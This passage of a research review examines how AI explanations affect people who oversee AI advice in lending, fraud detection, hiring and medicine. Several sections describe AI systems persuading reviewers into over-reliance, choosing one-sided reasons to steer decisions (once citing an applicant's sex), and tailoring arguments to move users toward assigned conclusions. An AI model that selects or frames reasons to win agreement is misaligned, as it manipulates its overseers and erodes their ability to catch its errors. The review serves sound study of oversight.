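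Some newer studies are closer to real lending. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) is a registered experiment with 200 to 300 loan underwriters and other credit staff that scores each decision by whether it later proved correct. It varies the form of the AI's signal rather than its explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) uses decisions about real $10,000 loans and gives some participants a stake in whether the borrower repays.

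### Credit officers and fraud analysts

Working loan officers may get more out of explanations than online participants do. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan officers could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors didn't substantially increase how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and effective. They did best when they noticed that the factors seemed to contradict each other. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Lu gives no figures in the interview, but the pattern fits the wider gap between *w* and *r* that is needed under the arithmetic of oversight.

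The officers saw the algorithm's factors without a language model's account of them. A fluent account could remove the contradictions that alerted them, just as explanations from the weaker language models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study hid oddities in a credit model. Pratama and Tseng warn that an invented credit rationale can be more persuasive than the correct one.

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have measured how many errors credit officers or fraud analysts catch with and without a language model's explanation, which is the largest gap in the evidence on finance. Developers are building such systems anyway. *CredWise* (2026) assembles predictions, explanations and lending policy for a human reviewer, but its reported tests cover only whether the components work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system already in use that writes summaries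 for analysts looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts had found SHAP charts slow to interpret, and said the summaries helped them decide sooner whether an alert deserved a closer look. They may be right, but faster decisions aren't evidence of accuracy, since a persuasive summary of a false alarm would also save time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that when an AI agent disagreed with a fraud classifier, the agent's coherent rationale created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

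A trial under way at a commercial bank could provide some of the missing evidence. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered plan to give 100 of 200 loan officers one of two versions of an assistant built on general AI models. The trial covers about 5,000 applications. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision, so they can count how often officers follow the AI when the two disagree. The assistant was due to run until the end of September 2026 and the trial until September 2027, and the registry lists no results yet. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so the trial will provide little evidence about applicants whom the officers wrongly refused. The registered comparison is between officers with the assistant and officers without it. Unless the two versions differ in whether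 they give reasons, the trial won't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

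## Experiments on persuasion and displayed reasoning in other decisions

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by giving everyone the same recommendation and showing only some people the reasons for it. Several teams have done this for decisions outside medicine and lending, such as which contest entries to shortlist or which job applicants to hire. The participants were not responsible for patients or borrowers, but the advice was equally good in every group. In the radiologist trial, by contrast, GPT-4 gave slightly better diagnoses when it reasoned step by step.

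### Screening contest entries

The largest study in a working organisation took place at MIT Solve, which runs annual contests for social ventures. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a contest on global health equity, making 3,002 decisions about whether an entry should advance. Of the screeners, 72 had ties to MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 came from its wider community. Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a bare recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or the same recommendation with written reasons.

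The consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* gives figures from the newest version of the study, published in 2026. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time, whether or not it gave reasons. Screeners without AI advice reached the same verdict as GPT-4 in 54 per cent of cases, so the advice changed roughly one decision in five.

Four experts also judged the entries, and the researchers counted a screener's decision as right if it matched the experts'. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone brought the screeners closer to the experts, but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they rejected more entries that the experts would have kept and let through fewer that the experts would have rejected.

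An invented example shows how this can happen without changing the total number of errors. Suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 100 entries, and the experts agree about 70 of them. When screeners see only the recommendations, they reject 56 of the 70 weak entries and 18 of the 30 good ones, which makes 14 + 18 = 32 errors. When they also see reasons, they reject 63 weak entries and 25 good ones, which still makes 7 + 25 = 32 errors but rejects seven more good entries.

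A loan officer who reads persuasive reasons for refusals could make the same trade, and the bank probably wouldn't notice. Okoone reports that the researchers think such explanations could be useful in fraud detection and compliance, where an organisation may want its reviewers to be cautious. They attribute the effect to people's tendency to give bad news more weight than good, though the experiment didn't test that cause separately.

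The findings have changed since the first draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024). That draft mainly contrasted objective criteria, which screeners could settle from facts, with subjective ones. It reported that when GPT-4 gave reasons, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but no more or less often on objective ones. The 2025 version mainly contrasted passing with rejecting. It found that AI recommendations led to better decisions than no help, with or without reasons, but by 2026 only recommendations without reasons did so.

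These are three analyses of one experiment, so they don't confirm each other. An effect detectable in one group but not in another may still be of similar size in both. The study is therefore better evidence that reasons didn't help than that they made decisions worse. Its benchmark is also an opinion, since nobody yet knows which ventures will improve health.

In the 2024 draft, screeners who clicked more when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they could see its reasons. The reasons may have given sceptical screeners something to check, which would be a hopeful sign. But screeners who had already decided to disagree may also have clicked more to look for support.

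### How persuasive the wording is

If reasons work by persuasion, stronger wording should make people follow the AI more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Each participant made 20 decisions with help from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right. A quarter saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The rest also saw reasons it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

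Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Reliance did, but not in the way Marusich and colleagues had predicted. Only the neutral reasons made people follow the AI significantly more than they did when shown the prediction alone. The persuasive reasons had a nearly significant effect, and the extreme reasons had a smaller one, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. A bank that told its model to avoid sales talk would therefore not have removed the problem of increased reliance.

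Then, in an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but reasons seemed to narrow the gap. With reasons, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good model more often without becoming more accurate. When there are only two possible answers and the model is right 70 per cent of the time, the change in accuracy is

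0.7 × (rise in following right predictions) − 0.3 × (rise in following wrong ones)

If reliance on right and wrong predictions both rose by five points, accuracy would rise by only two, which an experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss. Accuracy would stay exactly the same only if reliance on wrong predictions rose 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones. The flat accuracy could reflect either pattern, so it doesn't establish how much judgement people lost.

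The extremely persuasive reasons also slowed people down. The clock started only after the last word appeared, so the time taken to display the text doesn't explain the delay. About 23 per cent of the people who saw persuasive or extremely persuasive reasons were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31 per cent of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

A second set of experiments provides weaker evidence than it first appeared to. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two co-authors, in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's errors when it gave fluent explanations and 37.5 per cent when it gave only a number for how likely it was to be right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they issued a revision without the word "persuasion", which reported that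 the differences between their four kinds of support were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). The effect may well be real, but replacing explanations with confidence figures on this evidence would be premature, especially since the AI's stated confidence misled people in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

None of the models that gave these explanations had been instructed to deceive. But training a model on human approval can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct.

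### What only the reviewer knows

A doctor or credit officer often knows something that isn't in the record. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, built an experiment around such knowledge. Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers and learned from ten past decisions which candidates a company had hired. A formula determined the right answers. The chance that a candidate was a good hire rose with

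education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

where each rating ran from 1 to 5. The AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw the rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. Take a candidate with ratings of 4, 4 and 1, and another with 2, 3 and 5. On the first two ratings, the first candidate leads by 8.8 to 5.6. With all three, the second is ahead by 13.1 to 10.3.

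For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. For each candidate, participants first decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three.

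| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two stages | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues use "trust" to mean agreement with the AI, which is closer to what other researchers call reliance. When participants knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about four points. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

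"Crowds out" is a strong description of these results. Every group used the extra rating and became much more accurate, although displayed reasoning reduced the gain by 11 to 18 per cent. Part of that reduction may have occurred because the groups that saw reasoning had less room to improve. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first stage, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible. The rise in agreement during the second stage is more direct evidence of crowding out.

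Even a small effect of this kind matters because it persisted despite two common safeguards. Participants recorded their own decision before they saw the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. They also knew exactly what the AI had missed, whereas radiologists rarely get such a clear warning.

Suppose a patient tells the doctor, after the nurse has finished the notes, that she stopped taking her tablets a month ago. The model recommends a higher dose because her blood pressure has risen despite treatment. This explanation may accurately reflect how the model reached its recommendation, and it matches the record, but the recommendation is wrong. Similarly, a credit officer may know from a phone call that a small firm is about to lose its main customer, while the model cites three years of steady revenue. Checking the explanation against the file will not reveal the error in either case.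 The reviewer has to ask what information the model lacked, and an explanation that sounds complete doesn't prompt that question.

Explanations can also help people use private knowledge. A lender who sees which facts the model used can tell whether their own information is new or already part of the prediction. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented private information and improved their decisions. The two results may be compatible because Chen and colleagues had already told people what the AI lacked, which left little more to learn about that from its reasoning. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this possibility.

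In Chan's main experiment, participants acting as lenders became more likely to override an AI when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, though less so when the explanations were purely financial. An officer with a sales target might likewise prefer not to open the panel that shows the AI's reasons.

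### Reasons compared with evidence

A system can show the reviewer the documents behind its answer instead of arguing for it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online participants eight claims to check, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labeled each claim true or false, with a level of certainty, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open two source documents before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

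One group saw the verdict and the certainty figure with no explanation. Another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
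| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People given written explanations read less of the evidence, which is consistent with treating the explanation as a summary. Yet they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that access to it prevented over-reliance. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, while a doctor who orders another scan spends time and money and may delay the patient's care.

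The placement of the documents seems to have mattered. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed them between 10 and 28 per cent of the time. In this study, the text opened on the same screen, and all but three of the 208 participants looked at some of it. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants also differed. A bank could cheaply test the idea by putting the relevant page of an applicant's statement next to the recommendation.

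In the pilot sessions, participants had unlimited time and were asked simply whether each claim was true. They tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore limited participants to five minutes per claim and asked instead whether they would use the AI's verdict. When the evidence is short and readable, a reviewer may not need an explanation.

Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the documents less. However, in their figures, trust correlates positively with reliance across all participants but negatively within each of the three groups. These results are very hard to reconcile because the groups had similar levels of trust and reliance, so one set of correlations probably has the wrong sign.

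Eye-tracking offers some evidence that explanations replace checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who planned nurses' shifts looked more at the AI's explanation and less at the shift plan, but they did not accept significantly more of its advice. The fact-checking study also found that explanations changed where people looked without clearly changing what they decided. A reviewer who reads the explanation instead of checking the work could miss whatever the explanation leaves out, but these studies included few such cases.

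### Why the radiologists did better

Step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more accurate, while reasons brought no such gain in the contest or in Marusich's experiment. But radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning, so they resemble the other participants in the respect that matters most for oversight. The remaining difference, which needs explaining, is that the reasoning helped radiologists use good advice.

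Expertise is the obvious possible explanation, and researchers have tested part of it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. The study shows experts resisting bad advice, but it doesn't show that they gain more from reasons. On that question, the 2024 draft of the contest study found the same effects in experts and non-experts. But its experts were people with ties to MIT Solve, and working for a contest is very different from 13 years of medical practice. Chen and colleagues think expertise could either weaken or strengthen the effect of reasons, since specialists have more confidence in their own knowledge but may also be more impressed by their field's jargon. To settle the question, researchers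 would have to give specialists and laypeople the same cases, with and without reasons.

The evidence is stronger for ease of checking. The maze experiments varied it directly, and over-reliance fell when the explanation made errors easy to see. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* adds that explanations had little room to help in many earlier experiments, because the task was easy enough to do unaided or the explanation was as hard to follow as the task. A radiologist can look for the bright crescent that the reasoning mentions, while a contest screener has no similar way to check whether a venture is original. The results in the 2024 draft fit this account, because reasons swayed screeners only on the subjective criteria. Ease of checking may also explain the radiologists' gain, but this is a guess, since no experiment has varied it in radiology.

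Time pressure is also mostly a guess as an explanation. In a working-paper version of the contest study, Lane and Boussioux (2025) link the effect of reasons to the mental load of rapid screening, and the radiologists had no upper time limit. But everyone in the contest had to screen quickly, so there was no unhurried group for comparison. Time pressure also can't be the whole cause, because reasoning still raised participants' agreement with the AI in the hiring experiment, where they had to wait five seconds before answering.

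How much displayed reasons improve decisions depends partly on how accurate the model is. Suppose people choosing between two options accept ten percentage points more of the model's right answers, and ten more of its wrong ones, when they see reasons. Their accuracy then rises by six points if the model is right 80 per cent of the time, by four if it is right 70 per cent of the time, and not at all if it is right 50 per cent of the time. Reasons can therefore look helpful with a good model and useless with a poor one, even if they are equally persuasive. None of these experiments varied the model's accuracy to test this. GPT-4's diagnoses were also slightly better when it reasoned, which may explain some of the radiologists' gain.

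## Experiments with explanations that adapt to the user

In most of the experiments described so far, everyone in a group saw the same kind of explanation. An adaptive explanation changes with the person or the case. The system can select different reasons, shorten, reorder or delay them, or show no advice at all. It can base that choice on the reviewer's expertise, past answers, response time or stated confidence. A new loan officer might see how the bank calculates a debt ratio, while an experienced one sees only the figure that looks unusual. If a radiologist has accepted ten diagnoses within seconds of seeing them, the system might hold back the eleventh until the radiologist has entered their own diagnosis.

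Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, argues that explanations should adapt to the reader's expertise, to the stakes, and to whether the reader mainly needs to understand a decision or to contest it. This argument is conceptual, and the experiments adapt explanations to things that are easier to measure. Personality doesn't seem to be a good basis for adapting them. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during the study, but that personality questionnaires barely predicted it. A system would have to estimate the rate from the person's behavior while working, which would require data on which of its recommendations had been wrong.

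### Making everyone stop and think

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates and what to replace it with. A simulated AI missed the right ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

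| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent on meals where the AI was right, so forcing probably made people reject more good advice along with the bad. For the complete task, which included choosing the replacement ingredient, the fall in over-reliance (from 30 to 26 per cent) wasn't significant.

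Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though neither difference was significant. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, and this correlation is clearer evidence of a trade-off. A hospital that dropped the design its doctors complained about might therefore drop the one that was helping them catch errors.

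### Learning when to offer help

Making people slow down on every case wastes time when the AI's advice is good. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose between four kinds of help: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only on request. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. The researchers first gave 142 people a random mix of help. An algorithm then estimated which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, which differed in the participant's knowledge, the participant's need for cognition, the issue at stake and whether the AI was right.

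The researchers tested the resulting policies on 316 new participants and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the policy tuned for accuracy did better than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups using this policy were also more accurate than the AI. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 71 per cent. In the second, participants with a low need for cognition were right 77 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent.

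But the policy had access to whether the AI was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two options, a system with that information could have given the correct answer every time. The policy mostly learned to withhold bad advice. The experiments therefore show how people respond to advice with the errors filtered out. A system in real use would have to estimate when it was wrong, so it would help less.

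When advice was available on request, people with a low need for cognition clicked to see it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others, so one loan officer may use such a button often while another rarely sees the advice. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more about exercise from an explanation without a recommendation than from the full advice, but they also over-relied on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant, such as a point about the intensity of running for someone who wanted to become more flexible. Thinking harder about a reason like that may not reveal the error.

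*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted explanations to the user's trust instead of to the AI's correctness. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. Participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, decided again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent at other times. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent at other times.

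The adaptive explanations gave reasons for the AI's answer when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and raised accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, but did not reduce under-reliance. The approach also worked when a real language model gave the advice.

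This is among the most encouraging evidence for adaptation, partly because the system didn't have to detect its own errors. However, it relied on people reporting their trust after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, their methods couldn't reliably detect when it was high or low. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, which kept their trust in line with the AI's actual record. A radiologist may wait months for that feedback, so the trust they report could stop reflecting how good the model is. Each condition had only 20 doctors, too few to say much about different specialties.

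### Choosing which reasons to show

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the content of the explanation, using reasons that a language model wrote. Its two tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. An ordinary statistical model made the recommendations and was right 76 per cent of the time on income and 62 per cent on reoffending. GPT-4 was given each case and the recommendation, and wrote a short analysis of how each feature (seven for income, eight for reoffending) might have contributed. For example, it wrote that a person's ten years of education made a high income less likely.

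GPT-4 had no access to the statistical model's workings, so these analyses are guesses about why the model made its recommendations. The prompt also described the study's aim as increasing human trust in AI advice. Even so, many of the analyses went against the recommendation.

In the first experiment, 134 people judged incomes and 150 judged reoffending, and each person judged 15 cases. Some saw only the recommendation, some saw all the analyses at once, and some saw them one at a time in random order. Neither way of showing the analyses significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. With 40 to 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign of a large one.

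Li and colleagues then built a system that selects analyses for each person as they go. It works in five steps:

1. It predicts what the person would decide without any help, using a model trained on other people's unaided answers. These predictions were right 81 per cent of the time for income and 84 per cent for reoffending.
2. It combines that prediction with the AI's recommendation, taking account of how people and the AI each tend to err. The result is the target decision, the system's best estimate of the right answer.
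3. It estimates how likely the person currently is to choose the target. The estimate depends on the case, the recommendation, the analyses already shown, and whether the person clicked "agree" or "disagree" on each.
4. For every remaining analysis, it estimates how that probability would change if the person saw it.
5. It shows the analysis that begins the most promising sequence, and stops when nothing left would help.

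The immediate gain from showing an analysis *r* is

gain(*r*) = log [ *P*(target after seeing *r*) / *P*(target now) ]

For each *r*, the system adds the largest total gain it could expect from later analyses, then picks the *r* with the highest sum. If no sum is above zero, the person gets no more analyses and makes the decision.

Suppose the AI predicts a high income, but the target answer is "low", and the system estimates a 40 per cent chance that the person will choose it. The system predicts that showing the analysis of education would raise this chance to 52 per cent, age would raise it to 48, and occupation would lower it to 33. The gains, calculated as the natural log of the new chance divided by the old, are 0.26, 0.18 and −0.19. Looking one step ahead, the system shows the analysis of education first because it has the largest gain. If the analysis of age would then raise the chance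 from 52 to 55 per cent, a further gain of 0.06, the system shows that too. It never shows the analysis of occupation, which supports the AI's prediction.

The second experiment had 447 participants for income and 397 for reoffending. It added a group that saw analyses ordered by feature importance according to the attribution method LIME. The table gives the *p*-values for the adaptive system's advantage over each alternative. A dash means the paper reports no significant advantage.

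| Alternative | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, reoffending | Over-reliance, income | Over-reliance, reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | < 0.001 | – | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| All analyses at once | – | < 0.001 | 0.014 | < 0.001 |
| One at a time, random order | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| One at a time, by importance | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.034 | < 0.001 |

The system reduced over-reliance compared with every alternative, without significantly changing under-reliance. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because in the reoffending task it had no significant advantage over showing the recommendation alone. That comparison matters most to an organisation deciding whether to add explanations at all. People using the system saw two or three analyses per case, while the random-order group saw nearly five. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of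 analyses, adaptive selection still led to more accurate decisions than random order or order of importance, so the smaller number of analyses can't fully explain the result.

The selected reasons differed between right and wrong recommendations. For income predictions, the first analysis shown supported the AI in 59 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 25 per cent where it was wrong. If a model is right 76 per cent of the time, its recommendation has about an 88 per cent chance of being right when the first analysis supports it, and about a 63 per cent chance otherwise. The difference was much smaller for reoffending predictions, at 51 and 38 per cent, which may be why accuracy improved less clearly there.

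That information comes from the target decision, not from any information GPT-4 had about the case. A system could convey it more directly with a notice such as "our combined estimate disagrees with this recommendation". No group in the experiment saw such a notice, so the experiment can't show whether people needed the selected reasons or only the warning. The notice has a clear advantage for oversight because the reviewer would know that the system had reached a view. A reviewer who sees only the selected reasons weighs them as evidence, though they give just the side that supports a conclusion the system has already picked.

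The system sometimes picked reasons that an organisation wouldn't want its staff to use. One of the three analyses it chose most often to make people accept a prediction of high income was that the person was male. A system tuned only for accuracy could steer a loan officer with a reason that the bank's rules forbid.

### Designs that still need testing with reviewers

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose that a language model should act as a devil's advocate, questioning attribution scores instead of turning them into smooth prose. They list seven prompting strategies, including stating uncertainty, comparing rival explanations, looking for bias, showing which small changes would reverse the prediction, and adjusting the depth to the user. If SHAP and LIME disagreed about the most important feature, the model would point this out. Given an explanation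 that a loan applicant needed $5,000 more in salary, the model would challenge it and suggest other changes that might also have led to approval.

This is a position paper, and Suh and colleagues say the strategies still need testing. They cite an experiment in which groups found a language model useful as a devil's advocate, but groups can find it useful without catching more errors. A model that objects to every recommendation would probably raise both override rates, as a stern warning does. The objections could also be made up. A language model can report that a prediction is unstable only if someone has measured the prediction's stability and given the model the result.

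One of the seven strategies instead challenges users who disagree with the prediction, with the language model asking whether they have overlooked something that influenced it. This might lead a loan officer who had correctly spotted an error to back down. Results from *Adjust for Trust* and *From Text to Trust* suggest that counterarguments can help when a system uses them selectively, so a devil's advocate that raises objections only in doubtful cases is worth testing.

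Testing every explanation design on radiologists or credit officers is expensive, and a simulated reader could narrow down which designs to test. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a cognitive model of how people use two explanation formats. Weights are numbers that the reader multiplies by the feature values and adds up, while rules form a tree of thresholds. They watched 24 students think aloud and identified seven strategies, such as calculating roughly or following the largest weight. The model selects a strategy by weighing its chance of being right against the time it takes, within limits on memory.

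The researchers then compared the simulated reader with 340 people, who predicted an AI's classifications of wines or mushrooms and tried to reverse them by changing one feature. Weights helped more than rules with wines, but rules helped more with mushrooms. People found rules harder to use from memory, and they found it harder to reverse a classification than to predict it. The simulated reader reproduced most of these patterns and fitted people's answers better than standard machine-learning methods did.

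The simulated reader's strategy adapted, but the explanations stayed fixed. Nobody has yet shown that using this model to choose a format improves a reviewer's decisions. The tasks also measured simulatability, not whether people notice errors. A bank could use such a model to discard a confusing rule tree before a trial, but it would still need to run the trial.

### What the system is tuned for

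An adaptive system adjusts its explanations to raise a score, and the easiest scores to collect are user agreement and satisfaction. Suppose a model for loan decisions is right on 80 of 100 files. With one style of explanation, officers accept 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. With another, they accept 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Officers agree with the model on 92 files under the first style and 80 under the second, but they make 80 correct decisions under the first and 84 under the second. A system tuned for agreement will settle on the first style without being instructed to persuade, because persuading officers raises its score even when it leads to fewer correct decisions.

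*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that an AI's investment advice was more persuasive when its arguments were tailored to the user. In the experiment, 240 people ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned, regardless of what the participant thought. For some participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, while the recommendation and underlying evidence stayed the same. This framing raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's tone to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

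There was no right answer, so greater accuracy by the AI can't explain why these people moved. They reported feeling more influenced, but their ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness and response quality, didn't detectably change. A company that monitored only those ratings would have missed the effect. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible, which in a bank could mean the newest officers.

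A model of how a person responds to explanations can be used either to help that person decide correctly or to lead them to a conclusion someone else has chosen.

Tuning for correct decisions requires knowing which decisions were correct. In medicine, finding out can take months or years, by which time the hospital may have replaced the model. In lending, no one finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Refusals therefore never produce a recorded loss, and a system that learned from recorded losses would come to favour whatever explanations led officers to refuse.

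*From Text to Trust* works around this by replacing the unknown outcome with an estimate, which it calls the target decision. The estimate is weakest where reviewers and the AI make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that combining human and AI decisions helps less when the AI has learned to imitate human decisions, as a credit model does if it learns from lenders' past approvals. Their method also needs earlier cases with known answers to measure how people and the AI err.

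Organisations could also slip test cases with known answers into the queue. Srinivasan and Thomason describe earlier work that used such probe questions to estimate how likely someone was to over-rely on the AI. A hospital could use old scans with confirmed diagnoses. This would be harder for banks, which have few confirmed cases of wrongful refusal.

### Recording what each reviewer saw

An auditor can open an old file and see what the loan officer saw if the explanation was fixed, but if it was adaptive, two officers may have read different reasons for the same recommendation. A system like the one in *From Text to Trust* that shows three of seven analyses could present them in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 sequences for a single case. Rerunning the system may not reproduce the original explanation, which also depended on the officer's clicks and on a model of the officer that has since changed.

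The record therefore needs to contain more than the recommendation and the final decision. It should include the exact text of the explanation, its order and timing, the officer's responses, the model versions, and the signal that led the system to choose that explanation. It should also include what the system withheld. If an officer refused a loan after reading three reasons against the applicant, an auditor needs to know whether the system left out a reason in the applicant's favour. When the system chooses to show nothing, the record has to show that this was a choice and not a fault.

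These records can reveal patterns that no single file would. Li and colleagues examined everything their system had shown, so they could report how often it favoured supporting reasons and that it used a person's sex as one. A bank could check in the same way whether its system gives officers different kinds of reasons for applicants from different postcodes. It would also have to allow for adaptation when comparing its staff, since an officer who overrides few recommendations may have been shown more persuasive explanations than a colleague was. The bank could compare officers fairly by giving them all the standard explanation on a random share of files.

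Such a log also records how quickly reviewers work, how much they trust the model and how easily they change their minds. Officers who expect their manager to read it may change how they answer, for instance by reporting more trust than they feel, and the system would then adapt to inaccurate answers. A bank could reduce that risk by letting auditors see the log but keeping it out of performance reviews.

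## Evidence from working hospitals and banks

Some clinics, hospitals and banks have tried AI advice on their own patients and customers, with ordinary workloads and real consequences. Unlike experiments, which usually have both, these studies rarely have a known right answer for each case or a comparison group that gets the same advice without explanations. They can therefore show how people treat AI advice at work, but seldom how much the explanations influenced them.

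### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Since January 2025, a tool called AI Consult has used GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning that the officer may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

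Here the model reviews the officer's work, but the officer still decides whether to accept the criticism. The officer has usually written down a diagnosis or plan before the model comments. Some forms of cognitive forcing require this order.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers, some of whom had the tool and some of whom did not. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, and the study was not a full randomised trial.

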